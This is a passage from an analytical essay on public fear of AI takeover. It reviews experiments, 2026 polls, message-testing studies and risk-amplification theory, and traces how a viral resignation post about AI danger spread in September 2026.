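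People also seem to find autonomy in AI more threatening than sentience, the ability to feel. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, Anthis and co-authors (2025) described an AI system as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy increased perceived threat more than sentience did.

This fits takeover stories well, because the machine in all of them acts on its own. But the researchers in these experiments changed the machine, not the reader, so they estimated something like b1, the effect of hearing that AI doesn't need us. They left open whether people who already felt powerless reacted more strongly. So far, the sociological account explains the results no better than the idea that people respond to the content of a claim.

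### Robots, bosses and jobs

Xu, Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing both parts together in *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy*, which reports three experiments with 1,128 people in China. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort in unequal social structures*. In the first, 270 people read either an article predicting that robots would take human jobs or one dismissing robots as a fad. Those who read the threatening article felt less control over their own lives, so a story about machines can create the feeling that is supposed to make people believe such stories. People who felt less control also had a stronger preference for a strict hierarchy.

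The second experiment, with 400 people, used the same articles, followed by a writing task. Half the participants wrote about a time when they had been firmly in control, and half about an ordinary routine. The threatening article increased the preference for hierarchy only among those who had written about the routine. This is an interaction between a story and a sense of control, like b3, but the experiment measured how people want others to be ranked, not whether they expect a takeover.

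I would be surprised if every laboratory could repeat it, too, to judge by the record of such writing tasks.

In the first experiment by Stojanov and colleagues, people who recalled being in control felt no more in control afterward than people who wrote about dinner.

In the third experiment, 458 people watched videos of robots that either carried boxes and opened doors easily or struggled to do so. They also read an essay that said society was either well prepared for AI, with strong laws, or unprepared. The capable robots increased the preference for hierarchy only among people who had read that society was unprepared. Confidence in institutions seems to have calmed people, roughly as Wynne would expect. All participants in the three experiments were Chinese, and Feng Yu, one of the researchers, warns that people in more egalitarian societies may react differently.

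The preprint *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* used stories much closer to a takeover, about AI controlling humans. In an experiment with 314 people, those who encountered these stories became more anxious about losing their jobs to AI. The size of the effect depended on how useful people considered AI, but not on how easy they found it to use. A survey of 1,189 people found a matching correlation.

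This result runs in the opposite direction from the one the account describes, because people heard about machines ruling humans and then worried about their jobs. The researchers also measured core self-evaluations, which are people's general views of themselves and usually include whether they feel in control of their lives. They adjusted for these to check that the story's effect remained. To estimate something like b3, they would have had to test whether the story affected people with low self-evaluations more.

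### People who feel in charge of their own lives

Psychologists have long measured a related trait called locus of control. People with an internal locus think they mostly control their own lives, while people with an external locus think luck, fate or other people do. If feeling powerless makes people fear AI, those with an external locus should fear it more.

Some studies link feeling powerless to a more negative view of AI. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025), an international survey of 543 people, found that "internals", who believe they control what happens to them, had more positive attitudes to AI. This was partly because they tended to stress its benefits and neglect its dangers, so their view isn't necessarily more accurate. Dolan (2026), in *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence*, reports a similar result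 from 281 British and 281 Arab adults. In both groups, internals thought AI contributed more to their well-being, and people higher in neuroticism thought it contributed less.

Other research finds the opposite. *Looking towards an automated future* (Novozhilova, Mays and Katz, 2024) uses a survey of 1,150 Americans from the spring of 2021. Respondents said how comfortable they would be with an AI agent, defined as a smart computer that carries out decisions "that they make by themselves", managing a surgical team, a news desk, a construction site and so on. Few were very comfortable, but externals were more comfortable than internals with AI in every role except personal assistant.

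*AI as a boss?* (Mays, Lei and colleagues, 2021) reported an earlier survey of 2,254 Americans that distinguished AI as a peer from AI as a superior. According to Novozhilova and colleagues, it found that people with an internal locus of control were more uncomfortable with AI in powerful roles than with AI as a peer. They also cite research in which machine operators with an internal locus gave more commands to machines that tended to take charge, which led to more conflicting commands and more frustration.

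The two sets of results may be compatible. The surveys that favor the account asked about AI in general, which many people probably pictured as a tool. The American surveys asked about AI in charge, and a takeover is the extreme case of that. Someone used to running her own life might like AI as a tool but hate it as a boss, while someone who thinks other people decide everything anyway may not much care whether the boss is a person or a program.

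However, being comfortable with the idea of AI taking control is different from believing it will happen. A person can hate the idea of a machine boss but consider it very unlikely, and externals might calmly accept a takeover they fully expect. The American surveys also predate ChatGPT. And locus of control concerns life as a whole, whereas the account is about technology. A surgeon may feel in control of her career and still feel she has no say over the software her hospital buys.

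### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

There is also some evidence for the rival explanation, that people respond to arguments. In March 2026 about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

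Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, report the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. The average probability that they gave to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 gave a higher answer afterward, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. People who had known less about the subject moved further:

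| Had heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The figure for experts rests on two people who changed their answers, so it means very little. The rest of the pattern is what one would expect if arguments persuade people who haven't heard them before.

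These results should be read cautiously because the audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who also helped write the study. Respondents also had to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers were about what would happen if society failed to control the companies, not how likely a catastrophe was overall.

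Before the event, people who had heard little about the arguments gave about as high a probability as everyone else. Their estimates of around 50% can't have come from knowing Soares's case well. Headlines, films, trust in scientists or a feeling of powerlessness may have influenced them, or the event may have attracted people already inclined to give high estimates. The survey didn't measure how much control people felt they had.

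### The experiment still to be done

None of these studies estimated b3. Zhao's experiments and the Harvard event varied or supplied a story but didn't measure how powerless people had felt beforehand. The locus-of-control surveys measured people's sense of control but included no story. The Chinese experiments combined the two, but they measured something other than belief in a takeover.

The missing experiment is a fairly ordinary one. Researchers would first ask people how much say they have over the technology in their lives, preferably a week or two in advance so that the question doesn't influence later answers. They would then randomly assign half to read a case for an AI takeover and half to read about something else, and ask everyone how likely a takeover is. If the case raised the estimates of people who feel powerless more than it raised other people's, b3 would be above zero.

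It would take a lot of participants. Suppose that people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and that half the sample feels powerless. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 10 points from the story, researchers need about 280 people. To have the same chance of detecting a b3 of 10 points, they need about 1,100, because they are comparing two differences, each with its own error. A b3 of 5 points requires about 4,500. The Harvard survey had 89 people, so it could not have answered the question even if it had included the right survey item.

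A positive result would show that powerless people are more receptive, but not that powerlessness is the cause. They might also be more anxious or angrier, and that could explain the result. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how much control people really have, since having them write about a memory doesn't seem to be enough. An employer about to introduce AI software could let some randomly chosen teams decide how to use it and impose it on the others. If the teams with no say later found a takeover story more convincing, that would be much better evidence than any correlation.

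## How many people fear AI catastrophe, and how much it matters to them

Polls can show how common belief in an AI takeover is, but not whether a lack of control causes it. By September 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI might threaten humanity. That doesn't mean most of them think about it much or would do anything about it.

### Four things that polls measure

A person can worry about a danger when somebody mentions it, consider it likely, rank it among the country's main problems (its salience), or be willing to act on it. News reports tend to call all of these fear.

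The 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll combines the 38% who said they were very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The question asked about worry, named the danger, set no date and covered anything that could "potentially" happen. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% could sensibly answer "very concerned", since the outcome would be everyone's death.

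Other polls measure how likely people think the catastrophe is. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults from the same month. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% of all respondents were "almost certain" that it could. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. In October 2025, a YouGov poll for Yahoo had found that 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity and 63% thought it was likely to escape human control. At least one adult in ten therefore thought AI was likely to escape human control but did not think it was likely to destroy humanity.

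The Politico figure is higher than YouGov's, but that doesn't prove that more people came to believe in the danger during the year. A person who gives AI a one-in-five chance of destroying humanity might call that a moderate chance but wouldn't call it likely.

Gallup (2026) measures salience with an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The interviewer doesn't mention AI, so people name it only if they think of it themselves and put it ahead of every other problem. If 73 out of 100 people are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 70 of those 73 are more bothered by prices, crime or the president, only three will name AI.

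*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet in various polls from the period, around 60% said they were concerned about losing control of AI. The five-country survey predates the events of September 2026, so it can't show whether AI rose on the list afterwards.

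Willingness to act is the hardest of these to measure, because people can tell a pollster they would sign a petition without making the effort to sign one.

### How much changed in 2026

General unease about AI had stopped growing well before 2026. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. Between 2021 and 2026, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%.

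Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to have made people more comfortable with it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that 70% of Americans considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, and that the share who thought it did more harm than good was higher than in past years.

There is little sign that the warnings of September changed these everyday attitudes. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, much as in March. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20 said AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August. The poll had a margin of error of three points, and the margin for a difference between two such polls is about four, so the "new high" may be due to chance.

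This makes it hard to explain the reaction in 2026 by felt loss of control alone. The share of Americans who told Pew they feel they have little control over AI didn't rise between 2024 and 2025 either. A steady feeling can make people ready to believe a warning, but something else has to explain why they reacted in one month rather than another.

The belief also crosses party lines. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, and equal shares of the two groups were almost certain it would. Only 26% of all adults thought AI leaders' warnings about this were a marketing stunt.

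In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in AI leaders, including 45% who had none, yet Landymore concludes that the public largely believes what those leaders say. People may find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interests, or they may have reached the same conclusion for their own reasons.

### AI among the top ten fears

Every year Chapman University asks Americans how afraid they are of a long list of things. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in 2026 fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process ranked third, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, so the September warnings can't have caused the result.

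Ayhan's Turkish-language report, *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, gives the percentages for 2026. It also mentions that Chapman added questions specifically about fears of AI that year, which makes AI's first appearance among Americans' greatest fears much less dramatic. The 2025 figures come from Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

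| Afraid or very afraid of | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% |
| The US entering another world war | 55.3% | 58% |
| AI harming the political process | New in 2026 | 51.9% |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| AI hurting the economy | New in 2026 | 49.7% |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% | 48.2% |
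| AI replacing people at work | 49.2% | Outside the top ten, so at most 47.3% |
| Whatever ranked tenth | 52.7% | 47.3% |

Most of these fears declined, which made it easier to reach the top ten. Fear for the political process, at 51.9%, would not have made the top ten in 2025. Biological warfare moved into the top ten although fewer people feared it than the year before. The only AI fear with a 2025 figure, the fear about jobs, seems to have become slightly less common, unless Chapman changed the wording.

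Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, writes that people fear AI more than a loved one's terminal diagnosis. This claim is based on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, and it doesn't hold for AI's effect on the economy. Chapman University also asked people to rate each fear separately, so they didn't directly compare their fears about an election with their fears about a sick parent. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, cautions in the same article that the top ten fears give an incomplete picture.

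What people said they feared matters more for measuring belief in AI catastrophe than how high each fear ranked. Further down the list, Marketplace mentions fears that AI will hurt the environment, replace workers and harm personal relationships. All of these could happen in a society that people still run.

Marketplace also reports that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Using it may give them a sense of control over it, or people who like technology may have worried less to begin with.

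### How fast AI should develop

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but the size of the majority depends on the options they are given. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Four polls from September 2026 make a useful comparison:

| Poll | What people could say | Answers |
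| --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | AI is developing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly | 64% too quickly, about 25% right, 8% too slowly |
| Reuters/Ipsos (Reuters) | Slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for AI companies, including stopping until someone can evaluate safety, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
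| Politico (Landymore) | AI is now advanced enough that we should pause its development | 48% agreed |

Support for a halt was 48% in one poll but 30% in Quinnipiac's, probably because Quinnipiac offered "slow down" as a separate answer, which let people express concern without supporting a halt. In total, 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop or slow down, more than the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly.

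The parties differ more about the pace of AI than about its danger. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. Harris and Trump voters differed by 10 points on whether AI might destroy humanity.

About eight in ten adults also told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Few people would be likely to say the opposite. "Human control" is as ambiguous as "losing control", since it could mean that engineers can switch AI off or that voters have a say over it.

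### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does, such as when a biased system rejects job applicants. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three experiments on about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various risks.

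Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, they remained much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

Finding no distraction means little unless the study was large enough to detect it. If Hoes and Gilardi divided participants evenly among three experiments and three kinds of headline, each group had about 1,200 people. Each experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as about 0.11 standard deviations, so headlines like these probably don't distract individual readers much.

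Newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time, so extinction risk could still displace issues like biased hiring software from their agendas, even if every reader stayed just as worried about both. An experiment on individuals can't rule this out.

The headlines raised average concern among thousands of people, who can't all have felt powerless. This suggests that b1 in the equation for belief, the effect of the story on people who feel in control, is above zero, and that they too respond to what they hear. That counts against the strong version of the account.

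### Which messages might get people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings about AI would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they showed the messages to 1,063 Americans.

Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four of the messages, chosen at random. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages. When people rate messages one at a time, they often give all of them high marks. A message scores about zero if people pick it as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

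Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score. The paper's abstract says it did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

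The test has two main weaknesses. It measures only how messages compare with one another, so it doesn't show whether even the best would get anyone to sign a petition. It also uses only three messages to represent each theme, so a single message can strongly affect a theme's score. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have averaged about zero. Better writing might have raised the score for existential risk too.

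Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about things unconnected with their own experience.

The explanation based on death is the least convincing. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet they did better. The underlying theory also has problems. In the Many Labs 4 project, 21 laboratories tried to repeat one of its classic experiments and did not find the effect.

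The explanation based on experience fits better, and matches Ketelaars's finding that demonstrators remember claims about daily life. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for this explanation, because it drew a huge audience and influenced opinion although nobody had lived through a full nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, but an AI takeover has no such precedent.

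The most compelling message in the test was about jobs, but even that may not lead to action. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to them as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The researchers are campaigners who say openly that they want to mobilize the public for stricter AI policy. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to make AI risk a bigger public issue. The researchers take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. But they had to defend their strategy of talking about everyday harms instead, and they chose the messages.

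### AI as part of a wider grievance

Trippenbach and colleagues also explain why people dislike AI, and their explanation is close to the one based on powerlessness. In their five-country survey, only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people with lower incomes were more concerned and less optimistic than men and better-off people. Other research has found that poorer people trust institutions less and more often feel the system treats them unfairly.

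They infer that people judge AI as part of the system. Someone with a secure career and a good pension sees AI as one more product of arrangements that have worked well, while someone whose rent keeps rising and whose work is managed by an app sees it as another thing making life less secure. Their respondents described technological change as something that happens to them.

The argument is plausible but rests on separate findings that poorer people are less optimistic about AI and that they trust institutions less. These findings don't establish that the distrust causes the pessimism. Poorer people may be less optimistic because their jobs are easier to automate.

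The campaigners' choice of audience also fits the argument poorly, because one of the two groups they consider most worth approaching doesn't seem to have given up on the system. This group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", consists of highly educated people who vote, protest, and use AI eagerly but still worry about its risks.

If the argument is right, it helps explain the first step of the sociological account but makes the third less likely. People with a grievance already blame employers, landlords and social media companies, and can add AI to the list without imagining that it will take over. If powerlessness made takeover stories attractive, messages about existential risk should at least have done well among groups with little power, but they did badly almost everywhere. However, age and sex are crude proxies for powerlessness, and people can believe a message without finding it the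 most compelling of the four.

### Whether the 2026 polls overtake these results

The message tests took place almost a year before Coxon resigned. Trippenbach and colleagues could say then that three years of prominent warnings had not led to mass mobilization, that few people searched online for "AI extinction", and that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk.

Some of this is out of date. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Existential warnings can evidently get people's attention, at least when they come from inside the industry. The message tests couldn't have detected this because they compared short texts rather than speakers.

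The ranking of themes has held up better. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* still described job replacement as the main fear. Even at the end of September, after weeks of news about rogue AI, more people told Quinnipiac they were concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents.

The AP-NORC poll complicates this slightly, since people rated protecting workers and keeping AI under human control about equally important. But they rated each goal separately, and someone who considers both very important may still care more about one. Somebody would have to repeat the test with the same 18 messages to find out whether what happened in September changed the order.

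### Why Asia is more hopeful

*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. People can be nervous about AI without expecting a catastrophe, but the older survey that Dong and colleagues cite shows a similar divide in worry about harmful AI.

Felt loss of control can explain this only if Asians feel more in control of technology than Europeans and North Americans do. No survey seems to have asked Pew's question about AI in all these countries. The closest substitute is the World Values Survey, which has long asked people how much freedom of choice and control they have over their lives. Mexicans and Colombians usually give some of the highest answers, which fits Latin America's excitement about AI. The Japanese usually give some of the lowest,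 yet in earlier Ipsos surveys they were among the least nervous about AI.

People's actual say over technology doesn't explain the pattern either. German voters have more formal influence over how their government regulates AI than Chinese citizens do, so if lacking such influence caused the fear, Chinese citizens should be more afraid.

It is also possible that people in some countries feel just as little control but mind it less. The finding that Chinese participants cared less than European Americans about controlling AI is some evidence for this. In that case, feeling a loss of control could still explain why some Americans are more afraid than others, but not why Americans are more afraid than Chinese people.

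Economic history offers a simpler explanation. Many people in China, Indonesia or Vietnam have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived, and may expect the same from AI. People in much of Europe and North America are more likely to associate new technology with closed factories and insecure work.

Ipsos interviews people online, and in several Asian and Latin American countries its respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. In Seismic's five countries, better-off people were more optimistic about AI, so some of the difference between continents may reflect respondents' wealth.

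Differences in control might also help explain why Europeans and Americans seem to view AI differently. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey, run for the European Union, in which over 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively, and an American poll in which 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. They suggest that stronger labor protections in Europe might be part of the reason. The surveys asked different questions, so their figures can't be compared directly. But researchers could test the idea by asking workers in the same industry whether they expect AI to get out of control, then comparing countries where employers have to consult staff about new software with countries where they don't.

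## How a warning about AI reaches a mass audience

General unease about AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, so it can't fully explain why a warning that experts had been giving for years suddenly reached an enormous audience in September 2026. The spread of a warning also depends on who repeats it, how many people they reach and what those people have already heard.

### From a signal to a public alarm

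Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, wanted to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause an uproar. They described a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. Something happens, such as an accident or a leaked report, and produces signals, which are pieces of information about the hazard.
2. People and organizations pass the signals on. Scientists, regulators, journalists, activists and friends all act as "amplification stations", and each of them emphasizes some parts of the message, drops others and adds something of their own.
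3. The public responds. Each person notices only a fraction of the signals, works out what they mean, talks them over with others and decides whether to do anything.
4. The response has further consequences, such as lost sales, new regulations or lasting distrust, and these can spread to other companies and technologies.

Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation, and increased opposition to nuclear power. It may even have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering.

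The process can also shrink the response to a hazard. Kasperson and colleagues call this attenuation. In the 1980s, Americans showed little concern about radon gas in their homes or driving without a seat belt, although experts had documented both dangers well.

The source of a message affects how widely it spreads. Kasperson and colleagues expected people to pay attention to a group of Nobel laureates and to doubt a press release from the nuclear industry. They also noted that people tend to believe a statement more after hearing it several times, especially from different sources.

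The framework is more useful for describing public alarm than for predicting it, since any loud reaction counts as amplification and any quiet one as attenuation. For an AI takeover, it isn't clear which has happened, because experts have no agreed estimate of the danger to compare with the public's reaction.

Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested in the laboratory how messages change as people pass them on. They gave people balanced information about a topic and had them pass it along a chain, each person writing a message for the next. The messages became more negative the further they traveled, especially when the topic was one that people dread. Showing people the original information again did not correct the shift. A story about AI takeover has many of the qualities of a dreaded hazard, so it should also become more negative as people retell it. On social media, though, people can repost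 a warning word for word, which spreads it without changing it.

### When it is rational to ignore your own evidence

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains why repetition makes a claim more convincing. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When someone voices a fear, it comes to mind more easily for the people who hear it. Some of them repeat it, which makes it seem even more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein call this chain reaction an availability cascade.

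People may endorse a warning because they assume others know something they don't, which produces an informational cascade. They may also endorse it to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think, which produces a reputational cascade. The two usually reinforce each other.

An informational cascade can start with as few as three people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must say in turn whether a new AI system is dangerous. At first all three consider it equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each then privately reads a different test report, each of which has a two-in-three chance of being right.

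Ana's report says the system is dangerous, so she says so. Ben's report agrees, and he says so too. Carla's report says the system is safe. But she can work out what the other two must have read, so she has two reports of danger and one of safety. Each report doubles or halves the odds:

odds of danger = 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1

The system is therefore 67% likely to be dangerous, and Carla should say that it is, although her own evidence points the other way.

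A fourth person, Dev, now hears three people say "dangerous". But Carla would have said it whatever was in her report, so he learns nothing from her opinion and is in the same position she was. So is everyone after him, up to the thousandth person. By then everyone agrees, but their agreement is still based only on Ana's and Ben's reports, which make the odds of danger 4 to 1, or 80%. If a thousand people had each spoken only from their own report and all said "dangerous", the danger would be practically certain. If the system is safe, there is a one in nine chance that Ana's and Ben's reports are both wrong and everyone after them repeats the mistake.

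Cascades can spread both true and false warnings. The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026) describes a prank in which some computer science students walked into a crowded university computer room and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People ejected their disks, pulled out cables, screamed and ran from the room, and the students couldn't stop the panic. But Kuran and Sunstein believe that campaigns to start a cascade often do good, because they get people to discuss real problems that society has neglected for years.

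The number of people who repeat a warning is therefore poor evidence that it is true. Their agreement is stronger or weaker evidence depending on what they knew beforehand. If the reports in the example were no more accurate than coin tosses, agreement among them would be no evidence at all. Most people who hear about AI takeover have little evidence of their own.

### Why two people in a hundred can make the difference

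The same warning can die out in one year and spread everywhere in another, even if the audience has changed only slightly. Suppose that everyone who shares a warning shows it to 20 new people. If 4% of them pass it on, each sharer produces 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 new sharers, and the warning dies out. If 6% pass it on, each sharer produces 1.2 new ones, and it grows. Starting with 1,000 sharers, these invented numbers lead to very different results:

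| Round | New sharers if 4% pass it on | New sharers if 6% pass it on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 328 | 2,488 |
| 10 | 107 | 6,192 |
| 20 | 12 | 38,338 |
| Total after 20 rounds | About 5,000 | About 225,000 |

The second audience produces 45 times as many sharers as the first, although only two more people in every hundred are willing to pass the warning on. A typical opinion poll, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, could easily miss that difference.

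A steady feeling of powerlessness could therefore contribute to a sudden reaction by keeping an audience close to the point where sharing of a warning starts to grow. A small push from something else would then be enough to start that growth. Any other influence that makes people slightly more willing to share a warning could have the same effect, so this argument doesn't favor powerlessness over other explanations.

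In real social networks, people have friends in common, and a warning eventually runs out of new people to reach. But social media companies show popular posts to more users, so the 20 in the example would rise as the post spread.

### What happened to Coxon's post

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon posted seven messages on X. In the third, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could "kill us all" before the decade ends. The first post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and 167 million by September 12, according to a copy of the post in Geudens (2026), *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*. Three days later it had 169 million. About two thirds of those views came within roughly a day, and growth then leveled off.

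By Wednesday night, Coxon was explaining his fears to Anderson Cooper on CNN, according to Zeteo. In Kasperson's terms, the warning had passed from a personal network to the news media, where it could reach people who never use X.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, compares Coxon's numbers with those of two earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026, and his post drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Fortune says that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article and that an editor checked it, so the figures are worth comparing with other sources.

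The figure for Coxon holds up, but the one for Sharma is misleading. Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning*, which cites Forbes, reports 1 million views on the afternoon of the day he resigned. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports more than 7 million. If the higher figure is right, Coxon's post got at most about 24 times as many views as Sharma's, not 169 times. It got about 28 times as many as Leike's, so both differences are still very large.

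None of these figures is a count of people, because X can count the same person more than once, for example if they see a post on their phone and again on a laptop. Fortune (2026) nevertheless reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people, and Lichtenberg described the views as "over 100 million accounts".

View counts don't measure belief. Someone who scrolled past the post without reading it, or read it and laughed, counts the same as someone who was frightened by it. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so certain "after six weeks on the job", and everyone who opened the thread to read that reply may have added a view. The polls are a better guide to belief, and they changed far less than the view counts did.

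Repost counts give a little more evidence of how willing people were to pass the warning on. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces Coxon's post with 164,000 reposts, or about one for every 1,000 views. Lichtenberg reports 5,000 reposts and 1 million views for Sharma's post, or one for every 200. If Sharma's post still had 5,000 reposts when it reached 7 million views, the rate was one for every 1,400. These figures don't establish that Coxon's audience was keener to share, but they don't rule it out either, because the repost rate should fall as a post spreads beyond people who follow AI closely.

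### Whether campaigners planned it

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start a cascade to serve their aims, selfish or not. AI has many such people. In April 2026, for example, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that AI safety groups were signing up online content creators to spread warnings about the technology.

Some critics see Coxon's resignation as part of such a campaign. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI safety movement, writes in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) that there "appears to be a coordinated effort" to publicize it. Some evidence supports this. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher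 who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.

In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that Coxon arranged the interview and suspects Coxon asked advocacy groups to share his posts. But Lambert considers this normal and thinks nobody involved expected so large a response. The newsletter Obsolete argues that no fake grassroots campaign can produce 100 million views in a day. If one could, it argues, the AI industry would have a better image.

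Obsolete shows that money and planning aren't enough, but they may still have helped. In the example with 1,000 sharers, campaigners who recruit another 1,000 at the start double the total, a small gain beside the 45-fold difference between the two audiences. Coordination can explain the thread's quick start, but it is a poor explanation for why so many strangers kept sharing it.

### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

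Much had changed by September 2026, most of it at about the same time. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Employee letter, July 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority against data centers | No | Just forming | Yes | Yes |
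| News of AI agents attacking companies | No | No | Just breaking | Yes |
| Support from current employees | Little in public | Little in public | More than 1,100 signed | Several, by name |
| Main message | Safety comes second to products | The world faces many crises | AI may need to slow down | AI could kill everyone this decade |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | Over 7 million | No figure | 169 million |

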